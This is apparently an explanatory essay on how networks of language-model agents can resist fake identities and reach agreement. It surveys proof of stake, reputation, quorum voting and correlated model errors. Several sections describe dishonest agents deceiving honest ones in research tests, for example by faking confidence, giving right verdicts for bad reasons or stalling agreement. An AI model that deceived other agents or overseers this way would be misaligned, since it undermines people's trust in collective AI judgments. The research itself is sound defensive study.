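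Budish sees a way around this problem, which may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin. Its miners use specialised chips that can do nothing else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would make the attacker's chips worthless. Counting the value of the equipment as well as its running costs makes an attack roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as expensive. But this protection depends on the currency collapsing, which would also ruin the honest participants and might be what a saboteur wants.

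Agents can't rely on even this protection, because they run on general-purpose chips. An attacker can rent the chips for an afternoon, or use chips it owns and go back to selling ordinary computing the next day. Useful work doesn't solve this problem, since Basu ran Pearl's computation on ordinary processors, an Apple chip, and graphics cards from two manufacturers. Useful results also keep their value whichever chain wins. In Demirel's model, this can either strengthen or weaken the network's security, depending on who can sell the results and for how much.

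Qubic's campaign against Monero, for example, used redirected machines. Monero is designed for ordinary processors, so Qubic could point its miners at it without buying special equipment. Qubic probably never had the majority it advertised. Lee and Kim saw it find more than half of the blocks in some hours, but that is weak evidence of a majority. Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with 35% of the power would find at least half of them in about one hour out of fifteen by luck.

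### Stake, and when only the guilty pay

In a *proof-of-stake* system, participants lock up some of the network's own currency and vote in proportion to the amount. Splitting the money among a thousand names gives no extra votes, so nobody has to check who the participants are. The richest holders have the most influence, however. Ethereum, the best-known example, switched from proof of work in September 2022.

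The main attraction is that the protocol controls the deposits, so it can confiscate an attacker's money and leave everyone else's alone. This is called slashing, and it would supply the punishment that Budish finds missing in Bitcoin. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove three theorems about when a protocol can punish attackers who make honest participants accept conflicting records.

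The first theorem covers networks where messages arrive on time but honest participants may go offline. If the attacker holds at least half of the resources, no protocol can guarantee that the attacker is punished and honest participants are not. Suppose two groups hold equal resources, and the members of one are dishonest. They ignore all messages from the other group, keep a separate record as if they were alone, and publish it later. Someone who arrives afterwards sees two groups, each of which appears never to have heard from the other. Any rule that punished the dishonest group would punish the honest one if the roles were reversed.

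In the second theorem, all honest participants who hold resources stay online, but messages may take arbitrarily long. An attacker with a third of the resources can then get conflicting payments confirmed. While messages between two honest groups are delayed, the attacker tells each group that the other has gone silent, and the two groups go on to confirm payments that conflict with each other. By the time their messages get through, the attacker may have withdrawn the deposit and sold it, so the protocol can't guarantee any punishment, even one that would also hurt honest participants.

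The third theorem shows that a proof-of-stake protocol can punish only the attacker if honest stakeholders stay online, messages arrive within some known time, and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues suggest a time limit of days or weeks, long enough for people to contact each other by other means during an attack. Deposits have to stay locked for at least that long, or the attacker could withdraw before being punished.

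These conditions are awkward for agents because an owner who starts one for an afternoon's work would have to keep it running, or at least leave its deposit in place for weeks. If agents can join and leave freely, the first theorem applies, and slashing can't be relied on against an attacker with half of the stake.

### What counts as proof of guilt

Slashing also requires evidence, which Budish and colleagues call a "certificate of guilt". Honest participants have to receive it before the attacker can cash out.

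The protocol builds on Tendermint, in which a block needs signatures from more than two-thirds of the stake. If two conflicting blocks both get enough signatures, participants holding more than a third of the stake must have signed both, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The rules forbid signing both blocks. Any node can confirm a violation in a fraction of a second by comparing the signer's two signatures, without knowing the signer's motives.

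A bad answer provides no such evidence. If an agent signs a statement that some code is safe and other agents disagree, the signature proves that the agent made the statement, but not that the statement is false. Even a false statement may be an honest mistake. Stake-weighted scores, such as those in the AI network Bittensor, are still opinions expressed as numbers.

Slashing agents that disagree with the majority would punish a careful reviewer who found a flaw everyone else had missed, and agents would soon learn to predict the majority's answer instead of looking for flaws. Slashing an agent when someone produces a working attack on code it called safe is more reasonable, because every node can test the attack. The deposit then works as a warranty. Honest reviewers would sometimes lose money through bad luck, so they would have to charge for the risk. Reviewers would also go unpunished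 for flaws that nobody found before their deposits were released.

### Making agents prove their ability

Perhaps a network of agents should weight votes by ability instead of money. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network whose members answer questions and rank each other's answers. To join, an agent must pass tests in the subjects it claims to know, such as mathematics or programming. Good work afterwards raises its reputation, which determines how much its rankings count. If its reputation falls too low, the network resets it to zero and the agent must retake the tests.

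An attacker with *k* names must pay for *k* sets of tests. Larin and colleagues report simulations in which fake names are never profitable if the entry tests cost far more than taking part afterwards. Such tests also make the network expensive for honest newcomers to join. Douceur's point about timing still applies, since one capable model can take the tests under any number of names, one after another. The attacker could then switch to a cheaper model and use the capable one only when a name is in danger of losing its reputation.

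Larin and colleagues also try to detect names that support each other. If one agent ranks another in the top half much more often than chance would predict, the formula reduces the weight of that support. But good answers also end up in the top half more often than chance would predict. In a network of 35 agents, with the mildest of the typical settings they give, if one agent ranked another in the top half 90% of the time, that support would keep only about 6% of its weight. The formula could penalise two honest agents because one of them gives very good answers.

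Somebody also has to mark the tests. Larin and colleagues refer to a "ground truth verifier", and whoever supplies its answers decides who may vote. This isn't a problem if any node can mark the tests, as it can when the task is to find a working attack. But passing such tests is weaker evidence of how well a node will judge questions with no easy check, which are the ones the network needs to vote on.

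The paper's own experiment had about 35 nodes but only three underlying models, so it would be a mistake to count each node's answer as an independent judgment. Varied attempts by the same model did still help to find good answers. When every copy used the same setting for randomness, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 84.9% to 75.8%.

### Track records and the cost of a fresh start

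Buyers may not need a vote if they can look up an agent's past behavior. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and outside checks of their work. A public record makes it harder to hide a bad review, but an agent's owner can abandon that identity and register another.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this freedom harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

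When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The players could agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation permanently.

What does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. If players stay for ten rounds on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their encounters to make changing names unattractive. The average score per round is then

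1 − α / (2 − α)

which is about 0.95 for an average stay of ten rounds and 0.89 for five. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no other equilibrium does substantially better. So distrust of newcomers is not just prejudice. It is part of the price of letting people change names, and the price rises when participants don't stay long. For agents that exist for a single job, a reputation attached to the agent is of little use, and buyers will want to know about the owner.

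As with Demirel's miners, an owner can also fake feedback by having one of their agents buy from another and leave an excellent review. The payment returns to the owner, so the review costs only the transaction fees.

An explicit entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may exclude poorer honest participants. Large deposits and long entry tests have the same problem.

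### Credentials and the return of a trusted issuer

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person one name for a particular market and never issues them another. A technique called a blind signature lets people use their names without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a chosen name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The issuer knows who has an identifier but not which name belongs to whom.

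The credential would go to an agent's owner. A person could run a thousand copies of a model, but the copies would share one vote and one reputation. Firms are harder to count than people, because registering another company is cheap in many places. Owners could also rent credentials from people who don't use theirs.

This brings back a trusted party, though with a narrower job than judging agents' work. A dishonest issuer could create fake voters. Douceur warned that such authorities are easy to overlook. For example, a system that recognises machines by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign them, and one that uses keys built into chips depends on the chip manufacturer. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

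Even a perfect credential issuer can only guarantee that the voters have different owners, and ten firms with valid credentials may all be renting the same model.

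## Voting protocols run by language-model agents

A network that has a list of its members, for example because an issuer gave each owner one credential, can use protocols older than Bitcoin that decide by counting signed votes. Their decisions are final, so nobody has to wait for further blocks. But the guarantees hold only if few enough members lie and every honest member follows the rules exactly, which a language model might not do.

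### Why it takes four members to tolerate one liar

Suppose four agents keep a shared record of which of two sellers, Red or Blue, accepted a job first. One of the four may lie, and messages may take arbitrarily long. An agent can't wait for all four votes, because the liar may never send one, so it has to decide after three.

The record can't split, because one honest agent can't collect three signed votes for Red while another collects three for Blue. Any two groups of three drawn from four members share at least two members, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. At most one of those two is the liar, so an honest member would have to have signed both votes, and honest members sign only one.

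The argument fails with three agents if one of them may lie. Each agent has to decide after two votes, and two groups of two may share only one member. If that member is the liar, it can send a signed vote for Red to one honest agent and a signed vote for Blue to the other.

In general, suppose *f* of *n* members may lie and a decision needs *q* votes. Two groups of *q* share at least 2*q* − *n* members, and this overlap has to be larger than *f* to include someone honest. But *q* can't exceed *n* − *f*, or the liars could block every decision by staying silent. Putting *q* = *n* − *f* into the first condition gives

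2(n − f) − n > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

With exactly 3*f* + 1 members, a decision needs 2*f* + 1 votes, a number known as a quorum.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, without unforgeable signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them are faulty, even if messages arrive on time. Signatures remove that limit when messages arrive on time, but not when delays are unbounded. In 1999 Castro and Liskov turned the quorum idea into a system fast enough for ordinary servers. One member proposes a value, and the others vote on it in two rounds so that a decision survives if the group later has to replace the proposer. Bitcoin can tolerate attackers with almost half of the computing power only because it assumes that messages arrive quickly.

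### Software that counts votes and models that decide

The overlap argument depends on honest members never signing two different values for the same decision. A program can ensure this by storing what it has signed, but a language model may sign a different value after reading new arguments.

Whether the classical proofs apply therefore depends on what the model does. Ordinary software can count the votes, check the signatures and decide when to stop, calling the model only to supply a value. The honest members' records then stay consistent whatever the model outputs, though they may all contain the same wrong answer. The models can instead read each other's messages and decide what to propose and when they have agreed. The classical proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that honest members follow a fixed rule.

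In Hashgraph, each node works out from the shared message history how the others would vote, so nodes don't need to send votes. They all get the same result because they run the same formula. Ogunsina and Ogunsina base their proposal on Hashgraph but replace the formula with a prompt that asks each model for the most accurate answer the group can agree on. They claim that the system keeps "blockchain-grade properties", but nodes may reach different results because two models, or one model asked twice, can respond differently to the same history.

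A majority answer among models may change after they read each other's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a question with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 switches to 13, which is correct and becomes the majority answer. Ruan and colleagues also measured how often models change their answers after such an exchange. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 answers and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer.

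The Aegean protocol has software count the agents' answers and accept one only after its support has lasted for a set number of rounds. It doesn't wait for the slowest agents, which makes it 1.2 to 20 times faster than comparable systems, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. But it tolerates only crashes, not lying. It also assumes that an agent shown a better answer will match it, and a persuasive liar could exploit that willingness to revise.

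### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can run a voting protocol themselves. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round it sees a summary of the previous round, proposes a number with a short public justification, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

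Without liars, a few lines of code could solve this game in one round by having every agent announce its number and then adopt the lowest one announced. Berdoz and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs. The version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the one with 8 billion. Success also fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The paper reports 600 runs in total, although 25 runs for each combination of model, group size and prompt would make 300.

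Some groups received a warning that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. The larger model's success rate was 59.1% with the warning and 75.4% without it, and it reached agreement in half the time without it. This is a problem for an open network, where such a warning would be sensible.

Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight honest agents, all using the larger model, with one to four liars. Even a single liar made the success rate collapse. Most failures were losses of liveness, in which the honest agents ran out of time before agreeing. They rarely settled on an invalid number.

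The stopping rule may explain part of this. With three liars, which the one-third limit still allows, eight of the eleven agents have to vote to stop. If the liars never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

The liars also had to send everyone the same message, and they couldn't impersonate others or block messages. Agreement failed despite these limits, which is a bad sign for these models. But Berdoz and colleagues tested only one attack strategy and two small models from the same family, so their percentages can't be applied to today's strongest systems.

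### What later tests add

Anand and Pappas (2026) repeated the game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They counted agreement on any number as success, even if no honest agent had started with it. None of the 30 runs with 15 honest agents and six liars succeeded, although consensus is possible with that mix under classical theory. Some of these runs lasted 30 rounds, while the best classical algorithms need only seven.

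Anand and Pappas then added a filter written in ordinary code. If there may be *f* liars, the filter removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers and passes the rest to the model. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every run. The filter also worked when it was set for too many liars. When it was set for six but there were none, two or four, the agents agreed in all ten runs each time, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without it.

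The model still chose the next number, so this is good experimental evidence but not a guarantee. The filter kept working with more liars than the theory allows because these liars pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar who proposed numbers inside the honest range could get past it.

Some earlier results look better, partly because the tasks were easier. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), honest agents negotiating over a number usually agreed on one close to the average of their starting values. Berdoz and colleagues would count that agreement as valid only if an agent had started with exactly that number. A few groups in the 2023 paper oscillated without ever agreeing, and in others a stubborn agent gradually drew everyone towards its own position.

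Researchers at the University of Konstanz had agents choose repeatedly between two equally good options while watching what the others chose. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, all ten models tended to follow the majority, though less strongly in larger groups. Electronics For You's *AI agents can build consensus on a scale humans can't* reports that up to 1,000 agents could coordinate, depending on the model. Following the majority works well when either option is acceptable and no agent is lying, but it would also help an attacker who could fake a majority.

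### When two correct answers don't match

Consensus software compares values bit by bit. This works well for numbers, but most of what agents produce is text. If one reviewer writes that a login page lacks a length check and another writes that an overlong password can crash it, they have found the same flaw, but the software counts their votes as different values.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoid the comparison by having models score the answers. In this system, called DecentLLMs, worker models write answers and evaluator models rate each one from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency. Software combines the ratings and picks the answer with the highest total. Because one extreme rating can shift an average a long way, Jo and Park use the geometric median, the point *z* with the smallest total distance to the evaluators'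 lists of ratings *A*<sub>k</sub>:

z = argmin Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖z − A<sub>k</sub>‖

In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer between 66 and 100 points, and a liar gave it 0. The average score was 79, while the geometric median was 88.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park estimated that voting by a two-thirds quorum would get 64 right and majority voting would get 50. They assumed which answer a vote would accept instead of holding actual votes, so these figures don't show that DecentLLMs' scoring beats voting.

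Jo and Park also tested the system's resistance to liars on a single question with eight honest evaluators. It withstood six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the liar's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. This is probably because the liars all gave identical ratings, while the honest evaluators' ratings were scattered and partly cancelled out in the geometric median, which balances pulls from different directions. The honest evaluators weren't very reliable either. In the earlier example, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83 and a correct one got 56.

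### Whose confidence counts

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving more weight to agents that are sure of their answers. Each agent has a confidence between 0 and 1 and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence, so one very confident agent can outweigh six slightly less confident ones.

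Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven agents could reach the right answer even when six were "Byzantine", far beyond the one-third limit. But those six were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini, and were not trying to deceive the others. For each task, the researchers had picked ten questions that weaker models tend to get wrong. When the agents stated their confidence and could all communicate directly, the group was right on 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the safety questions.

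Zheng and colleagues got 100% on both tasks when they used a small trained classifier to estimate confidence from the models' internal activity. In an open network, however, an agent's owner would have to supply those readings and could fake them as easily as a stated confidence level.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if a liar always claims a confidence of 1. It compares this method with the paper's own, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to a fixed number of answers that it scores below its own, then revises its answer in light of the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven agents that could all communicate with each other. The HMMT groups contained three liars, and the other groups contained one liar and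 two weaker honest agents.

| Test and stronger model | Senders state confidence | Receivers score answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 (GPT-4o mini) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Commonsense (GPT-5) | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Receiver-side scoring clearly prevents the collapse, but it is less clear whether a strong agent benefits from taking part. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents got every question right before they communicated, so they would have done better to ignore the group. Weaker honest agents usually improved, for example from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

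The dishonest agents in these tests repeated a weaker model's answers, so the tests didn't include wrong answers written to score well. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. With seven agents and six rounds, the method needs 91 model calls per question, and it doesn't guarantee that the honest agents will reach the same answer.

### Certifying what the agents meant

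Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to have a quorum certify the meaning of an answer. Their agents judge claims about the climate. Each agent says whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and explains why. Software converts each agent's text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. With ten agents, up to two of which may lie, the software looks for a cluster of at least five that gave the same verdict and whose embeddings lie within about 37 degrees of a common centre. Five agents from this cluster then sign a hash of its combined embedding.

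The quorum argument doesn't apply here because two groups of five out of ten may not overlap. Honest nodes stay consistent because a broadcast protocol delivers the same texts to all of them, and each then runs the same code on those texts. The results still have to match exactly. When Xu and colleagues recomputed the embeddings, some values differed by up to 0.00000036. Rounding removes most differences of this size, but any that remain produce a completely different hash.

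The paper also describes an attack on its own protocol. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two dishonest agents also voted "support", creating a tie, which the published tie-break rule settled in favour of "support". The protocol then certified the honest minority's verdict with five valid signatures. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this but lowered the share of claims that reached a decision from 90% to 88%.

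The meaning check did not make the verdict any safer. To guarantee that the verdict is the one most honest agents gave, the cluster must contain more than (*n* + *f*)/2 agents, which here means at least seven. At most three agents can then back another verdict, so the winning verdict leads by at least four votes. But any lead larger than the number of liars guarantees that the winning verdict had the most honest votes, without a check of the agents' reasons. In tests on 50 claims, the cluster rule and the lead rule certified exactly the same claims. Xu and colleagues presented the certified meaning as an advantage in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that claim in this one.

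When set to reject 5% of honest texts, the embedding method caught at most 8% of attacks in which a liar gave the right verdict for bad reasons, for instance by quietly widening the period a claim covers. A simpler method compared each text's words with those most other agents used and caught 38% to 80% of these attacks, though Xu and colleagues didn't test a liar who rearranges the honest agents' words.

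Attacks are hard to filter out because honest explanations vary more than the attacks distort them. In a pilot with ten claims, a tenth of the honest texts lay more than 57 degrees from the centre, while typical attacks lay between 33 and 49 degrees away. Any cut-off strict enough to exclude these attacks would also exclude many honest agents.

Shorter answers helped much more than better comparison methods. In a small test on eight claims, Xu and colleagues limited answers to six words. The typical distance for honest answers fell from 25 degrees to about one, while the distance for attacks stayed at about 39. The honest answers were then almost identical strings, which ordinary software could compare without embeddings. Security reviewers could likewise vote on the file and line number of a flaw. The vote and the quorum's signatures would not cover their written explanations.

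## When honest agents make the same mistake

A group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members. The proofs assume that no more than three will fail, and whoever builds the system has to make that likely. Suppose the agents vote on answers, and an honest agent with a wrong answer counts as faulty. If all ten are honest, each is wrong on 5% of questions, and their mistakes are independent, four or more will be wrong together on about one question in a thousand. If they are all wrong on the same 5%, this happens on one question in twenty, even though each agent is just as accurate.

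### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for polling several models goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror answers a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time, and their errors are independent. Then a majority of the jury is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

For nine voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

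Σ<sub>k=5…9</sub> C(9,k) · 0.8<sup>k</sup> · 0.2<sup>9−k</sup> ≈ 0.980

Here C(9,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of nine. Three such voters would be right about 90% of the time, so adding six more removes most of the remaining errors.

Now suppose all nine share an error on 15% of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook. To keep each voter's overall accuracy at 80%, let each be right on 94.1% of the other questions, independently of the rest. The majority is then almost always right on those questions and always wrong on the shared ones, which gives

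0.85 × 0.9999 + 0.15 × 0 ≈ 0.850

Three voters reach 84.2% accuracy and nine reach 85.0%, but a million would still be at 85% because voting removes individual mistakes but not shared ones.

Aitken's suggestion to require more than a simple majority would backfire here. All nine voters give the same wrong answer on every question in the faulty 15%. On the other questions, at least one voter slips about two times in five, which breaks unanimity. If the group released only unanimous answers, about 23% of them would be wrong, compared with 15% under majority rule.

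*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same kind of model and gives a general limit on accuracy. Let β be the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A procedure that picks one of the members' answers can't be right more than 1 − β of the time, however it weighs the votes.

### Separate programs and one shared bug

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more.

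The programs were reliable, failing on average on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independent errors would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Voting still helped. Averaged over all possible teams of three versions, the majority failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenfold improvement. If the errors had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

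Bitcoin was an extreme case in 2010, when nearly every node ran the same program. On 15 August someone sent a transaction that created about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules limit the total supply to 21 million. The software stored amounts in a format that could hold at most about 92 billion. The transaction paid out two sums just under that limit, and when the software added them, the total wrapped round to a small negative number, which passed the check that nobody pays out more than they put in. A miner included the transaction in a block, and nodes across the network followed their rules exactly and accepted it.

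The nodes still agreed with each other and kept adding blocks, so the ledger was consistent and live but wrong. People noticed within hours. Nakamoto and other developers released a corrected program and asked miners to install it and build on the last good block. After about 50 blocks the new chain overtook the old one, and nodes following the longest-chain rule switched to it, which removed the extra coins from the ledger. But people first had to decide that the network had accepted something it shouldn't have. This error was easy to notice because it created 184 billion coins, while a vulnerability that every reviewer has overlooked is much less conspicuous.

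### How often models are wrong together

Models from competing companies might behave more like the students' separate programs than like copies of a single program. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

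Models with the same developer or underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer who hires agents from two companies may therefore get nearly the same opinion from both.

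Matching errors harm a vote more than scattered ones, because different wrong answers rarely add up to a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's score of 90.5%.

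In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the most common label among 100 human annotators. On 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' majority vote matched the key 72.0% of the time, and the best single model matched it 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

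Kohli translates the overlap into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

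The panel was wrong on 28% of all pairs, but on only 9.1% of the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed. So a strict threshold like Aitken's still filters out errors among real models, unlike in the textbook example. But it leaves about two-thirds of the questions undecided, and the 9.1% error rate is far higher than the rate of about 0.02% expected from unanimous judges whose errors were independent.

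AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation may come from the events themselves, since any sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

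### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models may fail together because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed model answers to 27,842 questions. The median pair of models had an agreement score of 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. Zinner concludes that most joint failures are consistent with shared difficulty and that high agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden common flaw.

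This is a fair objection to talk of an AI monoculture, but it doesn't make voting reliable. The jury theorem needs errors to be independent on the questions the group actually faces, and if nine models all fail on the hard ones, a vote among them won't correct the error. The adjustment also estimates a question's difficulty from how the models did on it, so a question on which they all share a misconception will look hard.

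Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. These results are compatible if models and people find different things hard. But Kohli's answer key has its own weakness, because when a sentence is ambiguous, the models may share a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't choose.

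The cause does affect which remedy works. If a question is hard for every current model, swapping one model for another of similar ability won't help much, but better evidence or a more capable model might.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes how nine AI systems adjudicated a paper that a scientific conference had rejected. After reading reviews by other AI systems, all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

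*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families against recorded human judgments of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans agreed with each other. But a panel of eight was worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Together, the eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

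According to Newsroom America, all nine adjudicators contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones, so the unanimous acceptance was not an isolated case. The adjudicators were the same systems in both conditions, which suggests that much of the shared error came from the reviews. Agents that vote independently can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same search results or the same summary.

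Discussion didn't help either. When the reviewers read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. In experiments with much smaller models, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups confidently agreed on false claims after discussion, and that it made little difference which agents could talk to which. Agents could publish a hash of their answers before reading anybody else's, which would prevent copying but not errors they already shared.

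All of these figures rest on the debatable assumption that the human decision is correct. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If eight models identify a real flaw that the conference missed, Mueller's comparison counts eight matching errors. Mueller's study is stronger evidence that the models produce similar judgments than that those judgments are wrong. That similarity is a problem for a voting scheme either way, because eight matching reviews then give a buyer much less assurance than eight independent ones.

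### When a group beats its members

Averaging works when errors are at least partly independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that such errors tend to cancel out, while the information the members share remains. Whether a group also beats its best member depends on how good the others are. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The weaker models often outvoted the best one, and the vote was on average 10 percentage points worse on a hard set of questions and 2 points worse on an easier set.

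But when Chen used six models of similar accuracy, small mixed groups beat repeated attempts by the best model alone, by an average of 2.7 points when each method used three answers. The correlation between errors was 0.42 across different models and 0.80 across repeated attempts by the same model. On mathematics problems the gain was 2.0 points, too small to rule out chance. Mixing models of similar accuracy therefore helps by a few points, compared with the rise from 80% to 98% in Condorcet's calculation.

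A group can gain more if its members can recognise a good answer that most of them failed to produce. In the Fortytwo network, Larin and colleagues have each node compare pairs of answers and write a short explanation of its preference. Software then gives every answer a quality score π, chosen to fit the comparisons under a modified version of the rule that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

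π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

A correct answer from one node can win this contest even if most nodes answered differently. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Larin and colleagues report 85.9% accuracy for ranking and 68.7% for majority voting with the same models. These are the developers' own results, and Chen's tests suggest that majority voting is a weak baseline. Still, the 17-point gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the common experience that a good solution is easier to recognise than to find.

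Ranking is less reliable when the judges resemble the models they are judging. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A wrong answer can therefore win a ranking if most of the judges share the misconception behind it.

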